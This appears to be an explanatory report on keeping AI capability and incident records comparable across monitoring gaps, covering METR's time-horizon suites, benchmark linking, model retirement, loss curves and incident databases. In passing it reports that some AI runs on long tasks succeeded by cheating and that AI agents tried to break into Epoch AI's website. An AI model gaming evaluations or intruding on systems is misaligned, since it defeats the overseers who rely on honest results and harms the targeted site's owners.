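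Epoch AI's scale is broader. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single index, built from nearly 40 benchmarks, that can compare models with no benchmark in common. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation combines item response theory with Bayesian statistics to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, while CAISI's uses results on individual questions.

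Overall scores are easier to get because other people publish them, and a record with 40 sources can continue after losing a few. But different testers use different set-ups. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular software engineering test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budget. Mixing results from several testers therefore adds small, unmeasured offsets. Epoch AI calls its index saturation-proof, which is fair as long as there is always a newer, harder benchmark that enough of the same models have taken.

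Gregory Lewis objects to reading growth rates off any such scale, arguing in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) that the size of a step comes from the modelling assumptions. Someone whose chance of outscoring you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% to 88% has not gained two equal units of mathematical ability. Lewis also suspects that the 2024 speed-up in Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons could be an artefact common to both. If he is right, linking through item response theory can still rank models from before and after a gap, but whether progress sped up in between would depend partly on the choice of scale.

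METR avoids some of this by expressing ability in hours of human work, a unit with a meaning outside the test, but this requires people to complete the tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a method that would make restarting much easier. It uses a version of item response theory that includes a second number for each task, measuring how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Across several benchmarks, estimated difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. If that relationship holds, an evaluator can estimate human times for a new benchmark from the models' results alone. The method gave a doubling time of about six months without using METR's trend. However, it depends on the linear relationship, and Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's own tasks depart from it.

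### METR's time horizons in 2026

METR's series ran into nearly all of these problems in one year. Most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less, as METR explained in February, and the best models were nearing the limit of what those tasks could measure. In January, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

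METR handled this change well by publishing results from both suites on its time-horizon page. Many older models have a figure on each, and these show that the size of the shift varied widely. The original GPT-4 went from 5 minutes to 4, about a third of a doubling, while the November 2023 version went from 9 minutes to 4, more than a whole doubling. An analyst who linked the two suites using only one of these models would have been badly wrong about the other. Both models are in the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in measured ability can change the time horizon a lot.

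The new suite lasted about four months. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its fitted curve crosses 50% depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR demonstrated this in March with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although this made the results strictly better, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the original estimate by 40%, to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because of a handful of machine learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Weaker models from the middle of the old test's range therefore provide a better link to a new test than models this close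 to the top.

The plot did not change after the May warning about results above 16 hours. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June but gave no robust figure, either then or in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The report also describes another difficulty with long tasks, that some runs that looked successful had involved cheating. Whether these runs are counted can change the result. Meanwhile, the models were evidently still improving. On MirrorCode, a separate test built by METR and Epoch AI, agents could rebuild complex programs that would take people weeks.

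Kinniment and colleagues restarted the plot with their update of 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR kept its measure of difficulty and added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Extending a suite is safer than replacing it because the shared tasks link the old results to the new.

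The reliability of the join depends mostly on how accurately the long tasks are timed. Cotra pointed out in March that more of METR's longest tasks had guessed completion times than measured ones. The guesses are rough, with 80% falling within a factor of four of the true value by METR's analysis. The estimated times for the longest tasks in a suite are also likely to be too high, because an overestimate can itself place a task among the longest. That would raise the time horizons of the strongest models, possibly by a good deal. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered them by around 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

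At a doubling time of four months, a time horizon grows about threefold, or 1.6 doublings, in the roughly six and a half months between the last point in May and the November update. If the timings of the new tasks are off by the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's check, the error in the join is about 1.2 doublings, or three quarters of that growth. The old tasks limit this error for models that still fail some of them, but much less for the newest models, which solve nearly all of them.

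Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks like these are worth measuring, but if models are weaker at judgment than at coding, a suite with more judgment tasks will give the same models lower time horizons. Combining both kinds of task in one series would then make progress look slower at the join. Separate series would avoid this.

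Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, published in October, a month before the update, warned specifically about this step. They write that longer tasks might not follow the roughly linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The relation could flatten again or steepen, and METR's usual statistical model would not detect the change. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time whenever a suite grows.

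Their results also suggest a way to join records with less reliance on human timings. They fitted METR's data with item response theory and plotted the models' abilities directly, on a scale stretched to match METR's, and these followed METR's published time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). A program could therefore link its old and new suites through ability, using the tasks and models common to both, and convert to hours only where it has good human times. Their better-fitting curve changes the estimates mainly for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the reanalysis gives little reason to doubt the recent part of the old series.

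Even if the records were joined perfectly, the shape of the trend would remain uncertain for a while. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves fitted METR's earlier data equally well. A straight line on the logarithmic scale reached a 125-year time horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a curve that bends upward reached it between mid-2028 and early 2032. The newest results are the most useful for telling these curves apart, but they depend on the join. If the new suite's figures are too high, a steady trend will appear to bend upward.

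### The 1986 reading anomaly

Shared tasks can fail to link two records even when their wording is identical. The standard example is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. Its 1986 reading results for 9- and 17-year-olds were far below those for 1984, and such a large drop in two years was hard to believe.

The comparison rested on questions that had appeared in both years, but in 1986 they appeared in different booklets, in a different order, with different time limits and alongside other subjects. To find out whether these changes affected scores, in 1988 the assessment gave the 1984 booklets and procedures to one random sample of children and the 1986 versions to another. Since both groups sat the test in the same year, any difference had to come from the procedure. In a 1990 report, Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick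 found that the new procedure had lowered scores, which accounted for much of the apparent decline. Beaton's advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," became a motto in educational testing.

Because of the mistake, the assessment's long-term reading charts leave out 1986, going from 1984 to 1988. Afterwards the program maintained a separate long-term assessment with fixed booklets and procedures, and modernised its main assessment without having to keep it comparable with earlier results.

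AI evaluators have an easier job in one way, because they can give both versions of a test to the same model and need no random samples. But they also have more settings to get wrong. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by the developer, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It also measured the capabilities of three American models with some safeguards switched off that are on in the public versions. A program that restarted with the same questions but a plainer prompt, or with the public versions of the models, could report a false decline like the one in 1986.

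### The order of work for a restart

A program that resumes after a gap will be under pressure to test the newest model first, but it should do several things before that, in roughly this order.

1. Run the old test, unchanged, on two or three models that have old results. If the figures no longer match, something other than the test has changed, such as the software or the model behind a company's interface, and the staff need to find it before they add a new test on top.

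2. Write down the procedure and keep it fixed: prompts, tools, computing budget, safeguards, rules on cheating and the way of timing people. The last of these is easy to forget. ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28 to 47%, so a program that ignored failures before the gap and counts them afterwards creates an offset of about half a doubling.

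3. Choose the shared models, starting with any that their developers are about to withdraw. They should span a wide range of ability and should neither solve nearly everything on one of the tests nor fail nearly everything on the other. With the spread in the worked example, five models bring the offset's error down to a third of the ordinary scatter, and the trend's standard error to about 1.2 times that of an unbroken record. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per model, that takes five to ten weeks if the staff test one model at a time. With a spread of 0.7 doublings, the same precision would take about 18 models.

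4. Run both tests on the shared models, and put some of the old tasks into the new test. More tasks are worth more than more attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against the 60% or so to be expected if the attempts were independent, so the later attempts add little.

5. Estimate the offset and its error, and plot the difference for each shared model against the model's ability. If the points slope, a single offset is wrong, and the program should fit the results task by task with item response theory.

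6. Test the current models, on both tests for as long as the old one can still tell them apart.

7. Publish the new results as measured and as converted, together with the offset, its error and the record of every run. Someone will eventually find a mistake in the link, and with the runs they can correct the whole series.

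## Which missed tests can be run later

A program that restarts can still test some of the models released while it was closed. How many it can test depends mostly on who has the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but most of the strongest models run only on their developer's servers, and the developer decides how long to keep them available.

| State of the model | Can an outsider test it late? | Main difficulty |
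|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Yes, while anyone keeps a copy | Matching the original set-up |
| Still on the developer's servers | Yes, until the retirement date | The model or its safeguards may have changed |
| Retired | Only if the developer reopens it | Permission and running costs |
| Open to testers for a few weeks only | Rarely | The same version may never be available again |

### Access to the model

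CAISI's test of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 shows what a late test of such a model involves. Staff downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face and ran the model on the center's own cloud servers, so they did not depend on the service of the developer, Z.ai. They tested a compressed version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. They checked their set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests, but they warn that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards and security. Anyone with the files can repeat the capability tests in five years, but by then nobody will be able to test the service as it was in 2026.

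However, open-weight models are usually not the strongest. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable of them when it came out in June 2026, and CAISI judged it about as capable as an American model from December 2025. A program that ran its missed tests only on open-weight models would have little data on the models that worry risk assessors most.

A closed model can be tested for as long as its developer serves it, which is often about a year. The six retired models in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lasted 12 to 25 months from the dates in their names, and the four newest lasted only 12 or 13. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Amazon and Google also host Claude models and set their own retirement schedules, so a model may be available there for a longer or shorter time. A monitoring program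 that closed for 14 months would probably be unable to test some of the models released in the first weeks of the closure.

In August 2026 METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, but it could still measure one because Anthropic does not plan to retire the model before 16 April 2027. If METR had missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it could not have tested that model after its retirement in February 2026. The public version of a model also includes any safeguards the developer has added since release, so a tester with an ordinary account will run into refusals and may record them as failures.

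Testers see some models only before release or inside a company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. In March METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It published that version's time horizon on 8 May, labelling the model "early". Anthropic marked Mythos Preview as deprecated on 9 June and has not set a retirement date. A tester who got access only after March might well have tested a different version, and could not have said how much of any difference from METR's result came from changes to the model.

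### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the parameters of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the loss to research, the disadvantages to users and the possible interests of the models. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a farewell message that the company would keep the model's parameters for future historians, but this was not a policy.

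A company can keep a retired model without letting outsiders use it. Anthropic says the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number, and it has made no general promise of access for outside testers. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid users can still chat with the model, and anyone can apply for API access, which a large test requires. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally, so a program that wants to connect new tests to a model from March 2024 has reason to apply. Anthropic has not committed to offering the same access to later models.

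The promise also has gaps that matter to a monitoring program. An early version like the one METR tested in March might not count as a model in significant internal use. The promise does not cover what happens to the files if the company fails. And to rerun a model, a tester needs its original software and settings as well as its parameters.

### What a late test cannot recover

Even if the model is preserved and a tester gets access to it, the result will differ from the one the same tester would have recorded in the month of release.

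Part of the difference comes from elicitation. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Some scaffolds are commercial products, such as Claude Code and Codex, which their makers keep updating, so a late tester will usually have better ones. If these raise an old model's time horizon by 25%, and time horizons in the series double every four months, the model will look about 1.3 months more advanced than it would have at the time. For some purposes the higher figure is the right one, because it shows that the model was more capable than people knew. But it shouldn't be compared with results from older scaffolds unless the tester has also run a neighbouring model with both the old and the new ones, as when linking an old test to a new one.

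Human comparison times are hard to recreate later. A program that reuses its old tasks can keep the old times, but one that writes new tasks has to time people again. METR's contractors average about five years' experience, generally get the same instructions and resources as the AI, and work as fast as they can. A programmer hired in late 2026 has probably spent much of the last few years working with AI assistants, and may be slower without one than someone hired in 2024 would have been. If so, the new tasks would be measured as longer, which would raise the time horizon of every model tested on them.

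A test that leaks after a model's training has ended can still be run on that model, because the model can't have learned it. But the model can look up the answers if the scaffold gives it internet access, and any newer model in the comparison may have trained on them, which would make the old model look too weak. CAISI's results suggest that public tests can overstate a model's ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on CAISI's own private software test it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Running a private test can also leak it. METR runs its private tasks on open-weight models only through hosts that keep no data, and a late tester may struggle to find such a host for an unpopular old model.

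Nobody can recreate how people were using the model. Asking people about their use works poorly even at the time. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Answers given from memory a year later would be less accurate. The developer's logs may still exist, but outsiders can't normally see them.

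### The missing prices of October 2025

A missed observation that cannot be repeated can cause lasting problems, as US inflation figures show. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys shops, service providers and tenants to compile the consumer price index. Because of the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, it collected no survey prices for October. It cancelled that month's index and said it could not collect the prices afterwards.

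The next index came out on 18 December. It gave a single figure, 0.2%, for the price rise from September to November, and put twelve-month inflation at 2.7%, down from 3.0% in September. Some of the drop came from how the bureau filled the gap. The bureau divides the rented homes in its survey into six groups and surveys one group a month, so it checks each home twice a year. For the October group it carried the old rents forward, in effect assuming that rents did not rise that month.

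Rents and the estimated cost of living in one's own home, which the bureau also derives from rents, make up about a third of the index. They were rising by about 0.3% a month, so leaving out one month's rise made the whole index roughly a tenth of a percentage point too low, an error that was slow to clear.

- The bureau surveys shop prices in most cities only every second month. Cities on the even-month schedule had no new prices between August and December.
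- The bureau was not due to return to the October homes until April 2026, so the rent part of the index stayed too low for about six months.
- Twelve-month inflation was too low over the same period. From November 2026 to March 2027 it will be too high by about as much, because the comparison starts from the low figures of a year earlier.
- Twelve-month inflation for October 2026 has no starting figure, since there is no index for October 2025.

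The Treasury had to fill the same gap because it uses each month's index to adjust some government bonds for inflation. Under a standing rule, it assumed that prices had kept rising at the last known yearly rate, which gave an October index of 325.604, and the rule makes that number permanent. Official calculations now use two different estimates for the same month, one assuming no rise in rents and the other assuming a steady rise in all prices.

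Carrying the last value forward caused little error in an index that rises 3% a year. In an AI series that doubles every four months, the same method would give one-eighth of the true level after a year.

The bureau recovered some of its October data. For a few items it uses data from sources other than its surveys, and it got most of that data afterwards. For AI, the equivalent is whatever the developers have kept in their own files.

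### OpenAI's loss history

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Outsiders can rarely measure the loss of a closed model, because companies seldom give access to the version produced by pretraining. Even an uninterrupted monitoring program could not have tracked loss for most closed models.

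OpenAI published its own record on 22 November 2026, covering 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It had measured all of them on one fixed set of text from its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that.

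Two days later, Cotra and Denain, writing with a colleague for METR, fitted a line with one bend to the figures (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Outsiders thus obtained four years of loss history and found a change of pace in it within a single week.

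Commentators disagree about how much the change of pace means. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so if the new tokenizer produced them, the later models' losses would be too high. The slow decline before 2026 would then be partly an artefact of the tokenizer change, and the ratio of 7.1 would be too large. Publishing the loss per character would settle this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

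In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) accepts the curve but suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied the research it had accumulated in the meantime all at once. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and extending it far into 2027 would be a mistake. This explanation is plausible, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is true.

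Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss although they came out almost three years apart. Using loss to fill a gap in capability records for those years would have suggested that capabilities had barely changed. The mismatch continued in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

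### What Anthropic redacted

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, went much deeper into a company's files. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR worked with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the material covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, the computing power spent on each, the scores of internal models and forecasts for future ones. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

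Little of this reached the public. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR stated its main conclusions freely and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

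Outsiders still can't check the reasoning or propose other readings of Anthropic's evidence, the way Ord and gw did with the curve within days of OpenAI's release. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out detail about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In it, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, but not yet a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested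 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Redacted evidence still exists, unlike an October rent, and the company can release it at any time. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that the full METR report contained loss figures like OpenAI's, though he had no inside information. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented it as a response in kind to OpenAI and said that companies rarely share such data. Late releases sometimes fill gaps in training compute data too. But a monitoring program can't rely on them, because both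 companies published their curves while arguing over whether loss should become the basis for limits on AI development, and each chose what to show.

### What to archive

A program can protect itself further by keeping its own files. To repeat a test, or run it on a model that was missed, the program needs the following.

- The exact name and date of the model version, the company or host that ran it, and the numerical precision. For open-weight models, the program should keep a copy of the parameters, since download sites close too.
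- All settings, including the system prompt, the limits on output and reasoning, and which safeguards were on.
- The scaffold as working software, with everything it depends on, saved in a form that will still run when its makers have moved on.
- The tasks themselves, with their scoring code, and a log of who has seen each task and which companies' servers it has passed through. Without the log, nobody can tell later whether a test was still secret.
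- Every human attempt, failed ones included, with its date, the person's experience, the instructions, and whether AI tools were allowed.
- The full text of every run, and the reviewers' decisions about cheating.
- Two or three reference scores that a new team can reproduce to check that the restored set-up works, as CAISI did with Z.ai's figures.
- A sample of answers from the public product, with the date, because the product can change even when the model doesn't.
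- For each test the program missed, the reason and the date on which the model will stop being available.

If money is short, the first priority is to save the full text of the runs. A later team can use it to rescore old answers with better methods, measure how long people take on the old tasks, or look for kinds of cheating that nobody knew about at the time, but it can't ask new questions of a model that no longer runs. A program that expects to close should therefore spend its last weeks running models near retirement on as many different tasks as it can, and leave the scoring for later. Sixty days' notice is enough for METR to test between four and eight models one after another, at one to two weeks each. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

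## Gaps in incident records

Testers can sometimes go back and test a model they missed, but incidents such as frauds and car crashes can't be repeated for study. A program that stops collecting incidents has to reconstruct them afterwards from what other people recorded at the time, and estimate how many went unrecorded.

### Recorded and real incidents

The number of incidents in a record depends on two things:

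recorded incidents = real incidents × reporting rate

Suppose 100 incidents happen each month and a database records 20 of them. If an interruption cuts the reporting rate from 20% to 10% while incidents rise to 150 a month, the database will record only 15. Recorded incidents will have fallen by 25% even though actual incidents rose by 50%.

A drop from 20 to 15 in one month's count could be chance. Over a year on each side of the interruption, the totals would be 240 and 180. The difference of 60 is nearly three times its standard error of about 20, so the false decline would look real.

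The trend is easier to repair than the level. Dividing the later month by the earlier one gives

real growth = recorded growth / change in the reporting rate = 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5

To correct a trend in incident counts, an analyst needs to know only the relative change in the share of incidents the database catches. If that share halved, doubling the later counts corrects the trend, whether the share fell from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

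The reporting rate can also drift without any interruption. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that growing public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while failures that have become routine attract less coverage. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the database understates the growth in harm even when its staff miss no reports.

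Tuberculosis statistics had the same problem as the opening example, on a larger scale, in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted clinics. The World Health Organization's *Global Tuberculosis Report 2021* found that countries reported 5.8 million newly diagnosed people that year, down from 7.1 million in 2019. It estimated that about 10 million people fell ill in each year, so the share reported fell from roughly 71% to 59%. Someone with only the case reports would have seen an 18% improvement, but estimated deaths rose from 1.4 to 1.5 million, the first increase in more than a decade.

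The organization could tell the difference because, besides case reports, it uses population surveys, death registers and, for the countries with the sharpest falls in reports, models of what happens when people go undiagnosed. The rise in deaths was therefore partly a modelled result. In 2022 reported cases reached 7.5 million, the highest figure since global monitoring began in 1995, and the organization attributed part of this to late diagnosis of people who had fallen ill earlier. The case count was therefore too low during the interruption, and afterwards it overstated new illness. AI monitoring has no equivalent of the surveys and death registers, so analysts have to estimate the reporting rate in other ways.

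### From event to entry

In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests, tried to break into Epoch AI's website. Epoch AI published an account of the attempt, and by mid-November the AI Incident Database had listed it as Incident 1828. Other entries from the same week came from a hospital's notice to patients about misuse of their data, a Japanese city's announcement of a bus accident, and a news agency's story about an indictment in Taiwan.

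An incident normally goes through five steps on the way into a record, and an interruption can stop any of them.

| Step | What might stop it | Can anyone repair the loss later? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the event | A company's monitoring misses it | Only if the logs survive |
| A press report, court filing or official notice appears | A local newspaper closes | Rarely, though court files usually last |
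| Someone submits the report to the database | The site is down or volunteers lose interest | Yes, while the article can still be found |
| An editor checks it, merges duplicates and gives it a number | Staff leave and the queue grows | Yes, with enough work |
| An editor or a program classifies it | The classification stops or its rules change | Yes, by reclassifying the saved text |

Losses at the last three steps happen inside the database, and its staff know about them, while losses at the first two happen outside it. For example, a database's reporting rate can fall because fewer journalists are covering the subject, even when the database is fully staffed and up to date.

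Even in normal operation the steps take a long time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database's quarterly summary for May to July 2026, lists 148 new entries. Of the first 122, 119 have a date. Only 41 of those 119 incidents happened in the three months covered, and 47 happened before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 after a facial recognition match.

The count for any recent month is too low and keeps rising for years as more of its incidents are added. If the database had closed at the end of July, its last months would have permanently looked unusually quiet. Analysts can partly avoid this problem by comparing how many incidents were known at a fixed time after each month ended, such as 90 days. This requires dated copies of the whole database, which anyone can make because the complete data are free to download.

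Outsiders may not notice that a record has stopped. In October 2025, researchers from Vanderbilt University, the University of North Carolina and Boston University examined the public data catalogue of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They reviewed more than 1,300 databases and kept the 82 that the agency had been updating at least monthly, according to Scimex's *Under the Trump Administration, US health data collection is faltering*. NBC News' *Dozens of CDC databases aren’t being updated* (2026) reports that updates to 38 of these had paused without explanation, and that 34 of the 38 had received no new data for six months. Nearly 90% of the paused databases dealt with vaccination or diseases that vaccines prevent, and only one had resumed by early December, according to *Pauses in CDC Vaccine Data Raise Concerns for Measles Surveillance*.

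The researchers thought that policy changes, staff losses and tight budgets had probably all contributed to the pauses, AJMC (2026) reports. They had to infer these reasons because the catalogue did not give them, and they had to work out from each database's own schedule whether it was late. According to ACP's summary, *Nearly half of CDC surveillance databases have halted updates*, they propose that each database display whether its updates are current, why they have paused if they have, when the next one is due, and what has to happen before updates resume. An incident database could do the same in a few lines on its front page.

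### What the public and official records contain

The AI Incident Database is running and growing. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covers 101 new entries, and the roundup for the following quarter covers 108. The entry numbers imply another 109 from February to April 2026. The database added 148 from May to July and 210 more by mid-November, or about 60 a month since August, compared with 34 a month a year earlier. Real incidents have probably increased, but the pace also depends on how much time the editors have and what they look for, and the entries alone don't show how much each contributes. People write and check the entries, which cover more than 5,000 reports according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026). The paper also appeals for sponsors as hosting costs rise.

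The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, still labelled a beta version, is automated and much larger than the AI Incident Database. Software takes articles from a commercial news service, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December, so it was adding about 29 a day, while the AI Incident Database added about two.

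Much of the difference between the totals in the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database comes from definitions. When *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared the two, hazards made up 37% of the OECD's entries. On 4 December the monitor listed two separate hazards for one fall in the price of Bitcoin, which was caused by investors' fears about AI and code-breaking. The next day it listed an investor's warning about human extinction as a hazard. The paper recommends checking for such composite stories before counting, and for entries in the AI Incident Database that group related events. It still considers either total a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

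If the editors of the AI Incident Database stopped work, new entries would stop or wait in a queue. The OECD's monitor would carry on without editors, but it depends on its news supplier and its models, and a change to either could suddenly shift the counts by an unknown amount. If staff have kept the old articles, though, they can run a new model over them and recompute the whole series. The OECD also shows incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has been falling. Using a share removes some of the effect of growing interest in AI, but the share also falls when other AI news grows faster than incidents do.

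California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, also lets members of the public report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a working portal for these reports. Large developers also use it to send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

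Very little of this will reach the public, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The totals will cover incidents that the office has reviewed since the last report, whenever they happened. If the office lost reviewers, the totals would fall even if the number of incidents stayed the same, then jump once the office caught up.

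The law's definition is also narrow, covering events such as large-scale catastrophe, a loss of control that causes injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Hardly any of the 148 entries in Atherton's summary would qualify, since most concern scams, political fakes, sexual images, invented legal citations and similar harms. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the law has not yet changed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to sort incoming reports among the design choices California still faces. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

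The European Union's AI Act has two incident-reporting duties. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have had to report serious incidents. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the accompanying code of practice asked them to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The second duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. Reports go to the authorities, and the Act does not require the authorities to publish them.

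For now, the public records cover many kinds of harm but depend on press coverage. The official records don't rely on the press, but they cover few incidents and aren't public.

### Backfilling from news archives

After an interruption, editors can search old news for the incidents they missed. This works well for famous cases, which many outlets covered and other articles still mention, but badly for a scam that appeared once in a local paper. Suppose a tenth of the incidents in the opening example get wide coverage, and a working database records all of those but only one in nine of the rest, which gives the 20% reporting rate. For a month with 150 incidents, the results might be as follows.

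| | Widely covered | Little covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Recorded in normal operation | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Recorded by backfilling | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The database recorded 20 incidents a month before the interruption and has the same rate in the backfilled period, although real incidents rose by half. Widely covered cases have also risen from half of the entries to three quarters, which would make the typical incident look more serious than before.

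*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents against companies' official filings, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies because the databases rely on media coverage. Filling gaps later from the archives of big news outlets makes this bias worse. It probably also favours incidents that ended in court, since lawyers and journalists can find a judgment years later.

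Editors can work against the bias, but then their choices shape the record. After noticing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that had received little attention abroad. This added at least 15 entries, a tenth of the batch, from a country of fewer than two million people. He warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurred. They are valuable because they record events that would otherwise have been lost, but a chart by country would make it look as if Kosovo had had a sudden crisis.

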